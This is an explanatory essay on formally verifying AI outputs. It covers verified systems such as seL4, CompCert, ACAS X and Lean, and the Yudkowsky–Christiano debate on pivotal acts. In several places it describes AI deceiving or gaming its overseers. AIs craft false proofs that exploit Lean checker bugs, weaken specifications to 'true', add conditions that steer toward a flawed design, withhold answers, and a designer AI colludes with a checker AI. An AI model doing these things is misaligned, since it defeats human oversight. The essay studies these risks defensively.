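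Harmlessness to people is even harder to specify. A medicine that cures a thousand patients and makes one seriously ill is harmless by some definitions and not by others. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme aims to use specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. This gives the specification a mathematical form, but someone still has to define "harm". Ammann acknowledges that specifications involve choices about acceptable risk. People would have to make those choices before Fischer's oracle could help, and the programme includes research on how people with different preferences could make them together.

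### Rules that an authority publishes

Sometimes an institution has the authority to decide what counts as correct. A tax office, for example, can publish the rules for calculating a tax bill. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose using such rules to check AI systems. In their scheme, which they call *proof-carrying output*, a named authority publishes a formal rule φ that a program can evaluate. The AI receives signed inputs x and returns an answer y with a proof that

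$$\varphi(x,y)=1.$$

An independent checker confirms the proof. Before acting on the answer, the user makes a cryptographic commitment to the question, rule, answer, proof, checker version and time, and records it on a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The user can keep the proof private until an auditor asks for it, but can't later substitute a different proof or claim to have relied on a different rule.

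Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax calculations, rules for self-driving cars and the transparency of recommendations. The rules must be precise enough for a program to decide whether they were followed, which excludes free-form prose. A proof also doesn't establish that the inputs are genuine or that the rule is a good one. Someone who hides half her income can get a valid proof for an incorrect tax bill. If a driving rule omitted cyclists, every car that obeyed it would still have a valid proof.

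The ledger makes it easier to work out who was at fault. If the car followed the published rule and hit a cyclist, investigators would know to look at the authority that wrote the rule. This helps when society can learn from an accident and amend the rule, but it helps much less when nobody can undo the action.

### Letting AI help write the specification

There is a good case for letting AI help write specifications, because people are not especially good at it. About half of CLEVER's specifications were flawed despite careful review, and AI agents found most of the flaws. LeetProof's specifications for VERINA contained fewer errors than the human-written ones. Lahiri reports that AI-written postconditions caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of large Java projects, including some that an established tool had missed. Ammann envisages people and AI writing specifications together,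 with the AI pointing out edge cases and hidden assumptions.

The objection is that people wanted a specification so they wouldn't have to trust the AI, but an AI that writes the specification, the design and the proof can fit the specification to whatever design it has. Benchmark designers already guard against this. Bursuc and colleagues prevented models from editing the specifications, because a model could otherwise replace a difficult postcondition with "true", which every program satisfies. In VERINA's full test, models have to prove their programs correct against a human-written specification, so they can't restate the program as its own specification.

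An AI can write a wrong specification without being hostile. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested whether models could write correct specifications for faulty programs. Some of the specifications accepted the faulty program. For all three models tested, this was mostly because the faulty program had led the model to write a wrong specification, rather than one that was merely too weak. For GPT-5.5, this was true of about 82% of the cases where a faulty program was accepted. Writing the specification before the program exists, as LeetProof does, removes this influence. Using different AIs to write the specification and the program should also help, provided that they don't share errors or cooperate.

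Asking an AI only for counterexamples gives it less influence. If it points out that an empty box meets the charger's specification, anyone can confirm this. It could still withhold a flaw, but people who check its counterexamples won't be misled into believing in one that doesn't exist.

Letting an AI add conditions is risky because, although new conditions can only remove designs, a hostile AI could use them to remove every design except a flawed one. Suppose again that one of a million valid designs has a fatal flaw. The AI could single it out with 20 conditions, each excluding half of the designs that remain. Each condition could be as mundane as a requirement on the spacing between two screws. Fischer's method would then return the flawed design, because it would be the only valid one left. To prevent this, a reviewer would have to reject any condition that she couldn't justify without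 the AI's help.

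## How verified systems have fared outside their models

A specification and a world model can both look right but leave things out, which people discover when the system runs. People have now attacked, randomly tested and used enough verified systems to show where they break. Nearly all of these systems are software, though a few control physical machines.

### A microkernel and a stolen quadcopter

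A *microkernel* is the small core of an operating system. It decides which parts of memory each program may use and which programs may communicate, so a bug in it can undermine everything else on the computer. Klein, Derrin and colleagues (2009) proved that a microkernel called seL4 does exactly what its specification requires, which implies that it never crashes. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler. The proof was more than 150,000 lines long (Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone, 2009, *Experience Report*).

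By 2017 the proof had grown to about 480,000 lines (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, *The HACMS program*, 2017). Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took another 11, and improving the proof tools took nine more.

The first seL4 proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware were correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) describes a later proof that the machine code matches the C, which removed the need to trust the compiler but not the hardware. The team was open about such limits. A slide in *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) advertises "0 bugs" with an asterisk that leads to "conditions apply".

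DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 in a programme called HACMS. Researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, and a Red Team of professional hackers attacked it. The Red Team could read all the source code and design documents, but attacks that required physical access were out of scope, and the hardware was assumed to work correctly.

A red team took over a commercial quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer. Researchers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software. They proved that the new software never misuses memory, ignores any message without valid credentials, and eventually acts on every valid message it receives. The red team spent six weeks trying to break into the rebuilt quadcopter by radio and failed.

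In the second phase, seL4 kept the flight-critical programs apart from an ordinary Linux system that ran the camera software. The Red Team started with full control of the Linux system and destroyed the camera software during a flight, but the quadcopter flew on normally. The researchers used a similar setup on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled. In the third phase, they added a verified *geofence*, a program that overrides everything else to keep the aircraft inside a set area. The geofence worked even when a maintenance worker acting as an insider attacker loaded malware.

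The improvement in security wasn't all due to the proofs. The original quadcopter had no security at all, and ordinary password protection might have stopped the first attack. The second phase is better evidence of the proofs' value, because the attackers were already inside the computer and seL4's proof specifically covered confining them to their part of it.

The researchers' proofs about the aircraft were also fairly narrow. Fisher and colleagues point out that jamming can stop the quadcopter from receiving messages, and therefore from acting on them. Similarly, a proof about geofencing software can't establish that the position readings are accurate or that the aircraft can fly home against a strong wind.

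### A verified compiler under random testing

A compiler translates source code into machine code. If it makes a mistake, a proof about the source code no longer applies to the program that runs. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy proved that this can't happen with CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C, so any safety properties proved about the source code also hold for the compiled code. The compiler and its proof took three person-years and come to 42,000 lines.

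In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs that each have a single correct result. Several compilers translate the same program, and if the translations give different results, at least one compiler has a bug. Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

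CompCert had bugs too, but only outside the proof. Six were in its front end, the part that reads the source code, which Leroy hadn't verified. One of them affected this comparison:

$$-1 \le (1 \;\&\&\; x).$$

The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and should give 1. CompCert's output gave 0, apparently because the front end treated the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into about 4.3 billion.

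Two further bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction has room only for numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The formal model omitted this limit on the assumption that the assembler, the program that does the last step of translation, would catch numbers out of range, which it did. The proof was valid, but it allowed an instruction that can't exist on the processor.

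CompCert's results were most impressive in the middle stages, where a compiler rewrites a program to make it faster. Yang and colleagues found bugs in those stages in every compiler they tested except CompCert. Those stages accounted for 49 of the 79 bugs they reported in GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, and 75 of the 202 in its rival LLVM. By early 2011, after Leroy had extended the proof to cover some of the rules the front end had mishandled, Csmith had found no mistranslations in CompCert's development version in about six years of processor time.

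That comparison makes CompCert look slightly better than it should, because CompCert attempts fewer of these rewrites. Its output runs about 12% slower than GCC's at a common optimization setting. Random testing can also miss bugs. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) note that after Csmith had apparently stopped finding new bugs in GCC and LLVM, other methods found large numbers of them. Still, this is the best evidence in the record that proofs prevent faults, because it comes from running the same kind of test on verified and unverified products.

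### Bugs next to the proof

Large online services keep copies of the same data on many computers, and it is notoriously hard to keep those copies consistent when some of the computers fail. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, many of which could crash servers or make them return wrong answers.

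The bugs were in three places, according to a passage from the study that Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quotes on a mailing list for safety engineers:

- *The specification.* Lecture notes from MIT CSAIL's *Study of correctness of verified systems* give the example of whether a request takes effect at most once. If a customer's computer resends a payment because the first reply got lost, a system without that rule could pay twice and still meet its specification.
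- *The shim layer.* This is ordinary code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. The proof assumes that it behaves in a certain way, for example that a message arrives either whole or not at all.
- *Auxiliary tools.* These include the verifier itself, so a bug there can make a failed proof look like a success.

Fonseca and colleagues also spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the hardest part to design, the protocols the computers use to reach agreement, and found none. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they didn't test comparable unverified systems, so their study can't show how many bugs the proofs prevented.

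A flaw in Wi-Fi security had a similar cause. When a phone joins a protected network, it and the router exchange a few messages to agree on a secret key. In 2005 researchers published a proof that this exchange keeps the key secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed that an attacker could still decrypt some of the traffic on many devices. The attacker tricked the device into installing the same key a second time, which reset a counter whose values must never repeat under that key. The proof covered how the two sides agree on the key, but not when a device should start using it. The attack never revealed the key, so the proof remained correct. Manufacturers fixed the flaw by updating their software.

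Engineers could have added that step to the model if they had thought of it. The processor flaws called Spectre and Meltdown, disclosed in 2018, involved behaviour that most models leave out altogether. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the work has already changed which data is in its fastest memory. Another program can detect that change by timing its own operations and use it to work out secret data.

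A model that describes only the results of instructions leaves out their timing, so a proof based on it can't rule out this kind of leak. Coopersmith (2026), in the mailing-list message *Re*, cites the two flaws as a case where proofs gave no protection because processors didn't work the way the models assumed. The same limit applies to seL4, whose proof that programs can't read each other's data doesn't cover timing.

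### Advice that keeps aircraft apart

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for airliners. When another aircraft comes too close, the system gives the pilot an instruction to climb or descend. The instructions come from a huge table that a computer produced by weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of false alarms. ACAS X is a useful test case because its specification concerns the positions of real aircraft.

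Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues published a formal analysis of ACAS X in 2015. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They proved which starting positions and speeds make each piece of the system's advice safe, assuming the pilot follows it within set limits and the other aircraft keeps its course and speed.

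The underlying calculation is simple. Suppose two aircraft are approaching head-on at the same height, and the system tells one pilot to climb at 25 feet per second. The pilot takes 5 seconds to react and then accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. The aircraft reaches the required rate of climb after another 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet, and needs a further 2.4 seconds to gain the other 61 feet. The total is

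$$5 + 3.1 + 2.4 \approx 10.5 \text{ seconds}.$$

The advice is safe if the aircraft are more than about 10.5 seconds from coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally. If they have only 8 seconds, the climb comes too late.

When the team compared their theorem with the table in the version of ACAS X then under development, they found *counterexamples*, situations in which the table gave advice that the theorem didn't classify as safe. A counterexample doesn't necessarily lead to a collision, because the system keeps reassessing and can tell the pilot to climb faster or to descend instead. The team therefore also worked out when a later instruction could still make up for an earlier one.

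The proof did not cover the whole design, but this was useful because the counterexamples gave the designers specific situations to examine while they could still change the table. The assumptions about pilots were harder to guarantee. A theorem that assumes pilots obey the warning system does not apply when they don't, as happened over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. An older system told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the crew told to climb descended because an air traffic controller had instructed them to. The two aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

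### Checking the model during operation

Engineers can't prove that the world will fit their model, but they can equip a device with a runtime monitor that keeps checking whether it does. A mistake in how the monitor's readings are compared with the model could make the monitor worthless. ModelPlex, a method Stefan Mitsch and Platzer introduced in 2014, derives the comparison from the verified model and produces a proof that it is correct.

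The charger shows how such a check works:

1. The engineers start with a proof that the charger stays within 50 °C if the model holds. The model is the same as before: at most 110 W of heat, cooling of at least 8 W per degree, and air at no more than 35 °C. As in the earlier monitoring example, 500 joules warm the charger by one degree.
2. They consider two readings taken ten seconds apart, T and then T⁺. Could a charger that fits the model have gone from T to T⁺ in that time?
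3. They turn this question into a formula that contains only the two readings. A charger that is already above 35 °C warms fastest with the most heat, the least cooling and the hottest air allowed. In ten seconds, the gap between its temperature and 48.75 °C then shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.16), or about 0.852. The readings fit the model only if

$$T^{+} \le 48.75 - 0.852\,(48.75 - T).$$

4. A small program in the charger evaluates this formula every ten seconds.
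5. If the readings break the rule, the charger switches off.

If a charger at 45 °C fits the model, it can reach at most 45.55 °C ten seconds later. With dusty fins that shed only 6 W per degree, at full power in the hottest permitted air, it would reach 45.94 °C. The check detects that something is wrong while the charger is still four degrees below its limit.

A charger can also pass the check when the model is false. In a room at 25 °C, a charger at 40 °C with the same dusty fins warms to 40.38 °C in ten seconds. It passes because the formula has to allow for a hot room, which puts the limit at 41.29 °C. If the charger also measured the air temperature, it could apply a stricter limit. A clean charger in that room would have cooled to 39.8 °C or less, so the higher reading would reveal the dust. Sensor accuracy also matters. In the first example, the difference that reveals the dust is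 only 0.4 °C, so a check that allows for half a degree of error in each reading would miss it.

Mitsch and Platzer add two other checks. One tests each controller command before it takes effect, which catches faulty or malicious control software. The other tests whether the system would remain safe until the next reading even if the physics deviated from the model by a limited amount. Neither helps against a large unexpected deviation, because the device can detect it only after it has begun.

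By then it may be too late. Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards an obstacle, and its model assumes that the brakes slow it by at least 6 metres per second squared. It can then stop within

$$\frac{30^2}{2\times 6} = 75 \text{ metres},$$

so the verified controller waits until the obstacle is 80 metres away before it brakes. But the road is icy, and the brakes manage only 2 metres per second squared. A tenth of a second later, the car is going at 29.8 metres per second, when the model allows at most 29.4. The monitor correctly raises the alarm. The car now needs 225 metres to stop, however, and it hits the obstacle at about 24 metres per second. No backup controller could prevent this, because the crash was already unavoidable when the car started to brake.

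The engineers could have avoided the crash by assuming icy roads, which is the kind of caution a sound overapproximation requires, but the car would then begin braking 225 metres away even on dry roads. The engineers could also have made the car test its brakes lightly while it still had room to stop, though both approaches require someone to anticipate ice.

### False proofs and AI-written programs in 2026

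Every verified output also depends on the proof checker, and in 2026 AI systems became good at finding flaws in checkers. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The proof used no suspicious axioms, and both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called Nanoda accepted it.

According to the Lean developers' postmortem, quoted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (skybrian), the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug, and the proof had been built to exploit both. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including any safety specification. The developers submitted a fix an hour after his report. *Lean 4 kernel soundness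 bug* (Brossard, 2026) uses the flaw to prove that 0 = 1 and quotes Lean's creator, Leo de Moura: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

Some of the usual precautions protect against some of these bugs. The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published required trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and a careful reader could spot this from an extra axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It worked only if malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel, so it didn't affect the recommended method of checking untrusted proofs. But that method didn't stop the bug behind the Collatz proof, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

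Two proof checkers are better than one, but by less than multiplying their error rates suggests. Suppose each wrongly accepts one in a million invalid proofs. If their errors are unrelated, both will accept only one in a trillion invalid proofs chosen at random. But an AI system that deliberately searches for a proof that fools both checkers could succeed if even one exists.

In September, Lean's developers fixed three more bugs that could let a false proof pass. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found all three using internal models and reported them. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), Nanoda caught the two exploits that an OpenAI agent had built from one of these bugs, but accepted a bogus proof based on another. The third bug affected only checkers built on Lean's own supporting software. All three require deliberately constructed input, so they pose little risk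 to a mathematician checking her own work, but more to someone checking a proof from an AI she doesn't trust.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post, warns that training AI systems by rewarding proofs that pass a checker will teach them to attack the checker. That seems likely for any checker with bugs that the AI can find. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found such bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle, which the seL4 team used.

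The record of AI-written software is more encouraging. Ten AI agents wrote a Lean version of zlib, a widely used library for compressing files, and proved that decompressing a compressed file restores the original x at every compression level ℓ, provided that x is smaller than a gigabyte:

$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(x,\ell)) = x.$$

(This theorem alone doesn't require the compressed file to be any smaller. Two programs that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it.)

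kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when another AI agent attacked the library with more than 105 million automated test runs over about 19 hours. The agent didn't know that anyone had verified the code. It found no memory errors in the Lean code, though such errors have plagued other versions of zlib for decades. It did find one in the software that every Lean program needs in order to run. It also found that a 156-byte file could crash the library by claiming to contain an enormous amount of data. The part that reads such claims had no proofs at all.

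People sometimes disagree about whether a bug is in verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in three cryptographic libraries. CE Labs, which makes the libraries, replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Both could be right, since a library can contain verified and unverified parts. A customer who hears that a library is "verified" probably won't know which parts were verified.

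Verification also finds faults in existing products. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes AI agents that read a codebase, write specifications and prove theorems with almost no human help. The agents produced more than 1,200 theorems about three projects and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

### How far this record carries over to physical designs

In these cases, the faults were nearly always in something the proof assumed. This is partly true by definition, because a valid proof rules out faults in whatever it covers. The cases also show that the proved parts withstood determined attempts by capable people, and later AI systems, to break them. They can't show how often verified systems fail in general, because researchers chose well-known systems to study and people rarely write about those that run without incident.

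The record is therefore good evidence that a verified charger will do what its model predicts as long as the model holds. It is much weaker evidence that the model will hold, because software has several advantages a charger lacks.

A program interacts with the outside world in a few places, such as its files, its network connection and the processor, so Fonseca and colleagues could look for faulty assumptions there. A charger exchanges heat with its surroundings through every surface, and dust, damp or a blanket can change that exchange. Fins also vary from one charger to the next and wear out, whereas copies of a program stay identical.

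Software is also faster to test. The agent that attacked the zlib library made 105 million attempts in less than a day. A test charger that takes four hours to fill a battery would need about 48,000 years to make as many attempts, and a thousand chargers would need about 48 years. Engineers therefore have to run far fewer tests and choose them well. The proof helps them choose because it lists the assumptions that need testing, but it can't show which assumption is missing from the list, which was the problem with both the Wi-Fi key and the processors' timing.

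Aircraft are closer to software than chargers are in one respect. Whether two of them collide depends mostly on a few positions and speeds, which their instruments measure constantly, and engineers have a century of experience with how aircraft move. For a new kind of device, such as a molecular machine, engineers would have no comparable record of past surprises to build a model from. Their first model would probably leave out some limits, as CompCert's model of the PowerPC did. CompCert's developers relied on the assembler to catch the bad instructions that resulted, and it did. The builders of a new physical device might not know which limits they had left out, and might have no check after the proof that would catch a mistake before the device was finished.

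## Whether a verified output could support a pivotal act

The builders of a new device can usually fix it after the first version fails, but people carrying out a pivotal act can't. They would have to find in advance the kinds of error that people found in earlier verified systems only by attacking or using them. Yudkowsky thinks this is hopeless because people couldn't check an AI output powerful enough to stop everyone from building dangerous AI. If he is right, verified outputs can't support a pivotal act, which is the task people would most need them for.

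### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky made this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. MIRI later published a lightly edited version. The argument is spread over several points and runs roughly as follows:

1. Once one group can build an AI that could destroy the world, others soon will too. Yudkowsky's figure is five more groups within two years.
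2. A group that builds only weak, harmless AI does nothing to stop the others. Somebody therefore has to carry out a pivotal act with a powerful AI.
3. No AI is both weak enough to be harmless and strong enough for a pivotal act. If the act didn't need a powerful AI, people could do it now.
4. The AI's plan would rely on things that it had worked out and people didn't know, so people couldn't predict the results from their own knowledge.
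5. Therefore no output exists that people could check and then safely use to save the world.

His usual example of a pivotal act is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most advanced AI. He doesn't recommend this, and offers it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be. MIRI's edition mostly replaces "pivotal act" with "pivotal use", but the conclusion has the same wording in both versions. It denies that there is any "pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's.)

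Yudkowsky says that nothing capable of a pivotal act is safe "in virtue of its weakness". That claim does not cover Fischer's oracle, which is supposed to be safe because each question allows only one answer, however strong the AI is. The argument against using the oracle therefore has to rest on the claims about what people can check, and the phrase "humanly checkable" does not settle what a program can check.

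### How much a proof checker changes

Several points on MIRI's version of the list are about the weaknesses of human checkers. Humans can't think through every option that a smarter AI considers, and the AI can choose what to show them in order to deceive them. Using a second AI as the checker might not help, because the two AIs could make a deal. Yudkowsky imagines the designer AI hiding the code for a new superintelligence in its design, and that superintelligence would divide the universe between the designer and the checker.

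A proof checker avoids these problems. It only has to check each step of the derivation it receives, and it has no goals, so it cannot be bribed. It can have bugs, as Lean's kernel did, but people can look for those in advance.

Yudkowsky also says that an AI's outputs take effect only after passing through the real world, which people don't fully understand. A proof checker doesn't avoid this problem, because it can't verify that the proof's model of the world is accurate.

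His claim that people couldn't predict the results of the AI's plan combines both kinds of problem. The AI might have worked out consequences of things people already accept, as with the Riemann proof, and then a proof lets them accept the conclusion without following the reasoning. But the AI might also know facts about the world that people don't. Those facts appear in the proof as assumptions, which the checker doesn't test.

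Yudkowsky illustrates his point with an air conditioner. Someone from the thirteenth century could study the complete design and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physical laws she has never heard of. If the design came with a proof, one of the proof's assumptions would be that a gas warms when compressed and cools when it expands. She could test that with a piston and a good seal, without understanding the rest of the machine. But if the specification said only that the room must get cooler, neither the proof nor her experiments would reveal that the gas in the pipes was poisonous.

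A proof therefore answers much of Yudkowsky's argument when the AI's advantage is in reasoning, but much less when it is in knowledge of the world. Destroying GPUs would require a lot of that knowledge. Yudkowsky himself says the machines doing it would have to operate in an extremely complicated open environment.

Researchers also disagree about whether checking outputs is enough. Tegmark and Omohundro write that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world, which suggests checking each output before anyone acts on it. Yudkowsky thinks letting people look at the outputs of a much smarter AI probably gives it enough influence to escape. If so, people would have to restrict what they read as well as what they act on. Alice's provability oracle and Fischer's method both try to do this.

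### Whether checking is easier than producing

Paul Christiano replied to the list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks the claim that people couldn't check such outputs is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In research and development, he writes, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". For example, testing whether a computer chip works is much easier than building one.

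John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disagrees strongly. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he says most of the things in his house are probably bad in ways he didn't notice when he bought them. For instance, his desk and screen can make him hold his neck at an awkward angle, which he notices only when it starts to hurt. Buyers who don't know what to look for can't reward manufacturers for avoiding these problems. He expects people who delegate safety research to AI to have the same trouble.

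Wentworth also imagines an AI giving him a formal proof that a particular fridge is the best one for him, judged by his own long-term values. He says he couldn't verify it, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof makes correct assumptions about them. He sees a similar problem in software, where he says writing a formal specification takes at least as much work as writing the code. That objection is weaker now that AI systems can draft good specifications for small programs, but someone still has to judge whether a specification describes what people want.

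One commenter replied that Wentworth had answered the wrong claim, since Christiano had said that checking is easier than producing, not that checking is easy. A buyer who misses some of a fridge's flaws would do far worse if he had to build a fridge himself. Another commenter pointed out that he can tell whether a bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one.

For most research, Christiano's claim that checking work is easier than producing it is sufficient, because delegating the work is worthwhile if checking catches most errors and people can fix the rest later. For an act that nobody can undo, the checking also has to be good enough to rely on without later fixes. Wentworth similarly says that a single property can block the whole approach if people's survival depends on it and they can't verify it. His candidates include whether an AI is strategically deceiving people and whether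 it will build another AI.

The comparison between checking and producing makes sense only once someone has stated the task formally. One of Wentworth's commenters contrasted choosing a fridge with counting the assignments that satisfy a logical formula. Trying every assignment would solve the counting problem, even if it took longer than the age of the universe. But nobody can describe even a very slow method for finding the best fridge, because nobody has written down what "best" means. If someone wrote a formula that gave each fridge a score, a program could easily calculate all the scores and pick the highest. Nearly all the difficulty is in writing that formula, and theorems about NP and PSPACE don't apply until someone has written it.

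Formal proof also removes one reason checking can be harder than producing. Another commenter noted that a programmer can stick to methods she understands, whereas a reviewer has to deal with whatever other people send her. With a formal proof, the author has to write in the checker's language, and the checker rejects everything else. Christiano's claim is therefore very plausible once a task has a formal statement, for any answer with a proof of manageable length. Wentworth's examples mostly concern the work that comes before the formal statement.

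One of them also uses an example to show why a one-off project is so demanding. A company has 100 workers, each making one part of an expensive product that works only if every part is right. The product fails, and the worker who made one of the connectors can't tell whether it was his fault. If each part has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the product has only about a 37% chance of working. For a 95% chance of success, each part would need about a 99.95% chance of being right.

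A verified design would help because engineers could prove that the product works if every part meets its specification, and then inspect the parts one by one. They would still miss any requirement that the specifications left out.

### Four things people might ask for

Arbital's *Pivotal act* warns against using the term loosely. A small chance of influencing an enormous outcome is not the same as changing that outcome. For example, someone seeking a grant might stretch the term by arguing that unemployment caused by AI would slow economic growth, which would make countries more hostile and an AI arms race harder to prevent. By this standard, even a revolutionary output may not be pivotal.

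| Output | What people could prove | What they must assume | What they must still do | Decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology design | The device works, and a stated process makes it | The physics, the chemistry and the limits on manufacturing errors | Build it and use it to stop dangerous AI projects | Possibly, depending on how people use it |
| Mathematical theorem | The theorem itself | The axioms | Find a use for it | No |
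| Design for a safer AI | The AI has a formally defined property | The definition captures safety, and the hardware behaves as modelled | Write the definition, run the AI and decide what to ask of it | Possibly, if the AI could then act |
| Verified replacement software | The software meets its specification whatever messages it receives | The hardware behaves as modelled, and attackers have no physical access | Persuade owners to install and maintain it | Not by itself |

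Fischer says that nanotechnology designs would clearly make a pivotal act possible if people could specify them. Even if someone could build such a device, a proof about what it does would not establish that the act would succeed. Suppose an AI proved that a device disables a certain kind of chip and harms nothing else. People might still build dangerous AI within the next ten years with chips they had hidden or chips of another kind, and governments might retaliate. Proving that the act would succeed would require a world model that covers all these responses, and nobody has proposed a credible one.

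A theorem needs no model of the physical world, but it doesn't stop anyone from doing anything. The strongest candidate for a decisive mathematical output is a very powerful solver that one group keeps secret. Even if the group used the solver to break codes and make a fortune, the group would still have to use its advantage to impose lasting limits on everyone else's AI research, probably against the wishes of several governments. The solver couldn't prove in advance that this would work. A secret solver could therefore help fund a pivotal act without being one itself.

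A design for a safer AI could be more powerful, because the AI could do things that its makers couldn't. But it is hard to specify what to prove about such a design. MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause its own shutdown. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that the approach is unworkable. Christiano thinks it is weak evidence, since MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. Either way, an AI can't prove that a design has this property until someone defines it.

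People could already ask for proofs of more modest properties, such as that a program stops within an hour or sends messages only through one channel. These proofs would be useful, but an AI with both properties could still write a harmful plan within the hour. If people wanted the new AI to plan a pivotal act, they would again have to decide whether to trust its plan.

If a project needs several outputs, an AI that withholds answers might supply a nanotechnology design but not a design for a safer AI, and so push people towards the more dangerous project. Fischer suggests deciding in advance which question will follow each possible response. He also suggests running several AIs and dropping any that seem to withhold answers. But he concedes that people may not be able to plan every question in advance, and that they can't easily tell a refusal from a failure when they don't know how hard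 the question is.

Verified software is the output people know most about. The HACMS quadcopter resisted attacks that had succeeded against the original, and its makers could learn this by testing it. If people replaced most of the world's critical software with verified versions, a hostile AI would have fewer ways to gain power by hacking. But this wouldn't stop anyone from building such an AI on their own computers, so verified software could be decisive only as part of a larger effort.

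### Spreading the work over many institutions

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has proposed a larger effort of this kind. He first argued, in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), that an institution does harm even by planning a pivotal act on its own. He had in mind a group that intends to use AI to shut down all other AI projects by force, for example through sabotage.

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) explains the harm. Other AI companies would fear that the group might destroy the world by mistake, so they would attempt their own pivotal acts first. The group would also have to recruit people willing to violate property rights and national borders, and its leader would have to worry that these recruits might one day violate his rights too.

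Critch would rather aim for a *pivotal process*, in which many institutions bring about the same outcome piece by piece. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet is much more secure and a network of devices can physically shut down equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built part of it.

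Verified outputs suit a process better than a single act. Each company can check the proof for its own software, install it on a few machines and go back to the old version if something goes wrong. The companies don't have to trust one another or the AI that wrote the software.

Yudkowsky replied under Critch's post that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AIs would make every system "formally unhackable", even against hardware attacks such as Rowhammer, which corrupts data in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. He also asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused.

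A commenter who works on hardware and software systems thought the hardware problem was manageable. He said Rowhammer normally requires the attacker to run code on the target machine for minutes or even days. He also said a machine can be effectively unhackable if it runs only fixed code, drops unexpected messages and has three separate computers that compare results.

Detecting rogue AI is harder, because the machines that do it have to process whatever a suspect sends. The commenter assumed that an attacker might take over some of these machines and designed the system to limit the damage. Each machine could report only by filling in a fixed form, which a separate, simpler device would send to a supervising computer with no connection to the outside network. Each machine would also send a regular signal so that the supervising computer could detect a crash, and a person would review every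 alert.

Engineers could probably prove much of this, including that a hijacked machine can send the supervisor only a completed form. But they couldn't prove that the system would detect rogue AI, because nobody knows how to specify what it should look for. The commenter doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" described any definite behaviour. Another participant agreed, adding that the designers would have to keep updating the detection software as AI improved. Each update would give attackers another chance to introduce a flaw.

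Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, also dislikes the term "pivotal act" and prefers to talk about an "AI defense system". Her term leaves open what form the defence would take and who would run it, but she expects it would need an aligned AI capable enough to defend against hostile ones. Verified software might then be part of the defence, but people would still have to work out how to build an AI they can trust.

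Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AI systems could reduce the danger in many ways, including by speeding up safety research, convincingly demonstrating the risks, and taking up opportunities that a hostile AI would otherwise use to grow rapidly. If he is right, verified software would be worth having even though it isn't decisive. ARIA turned to resilience for a similar reason.

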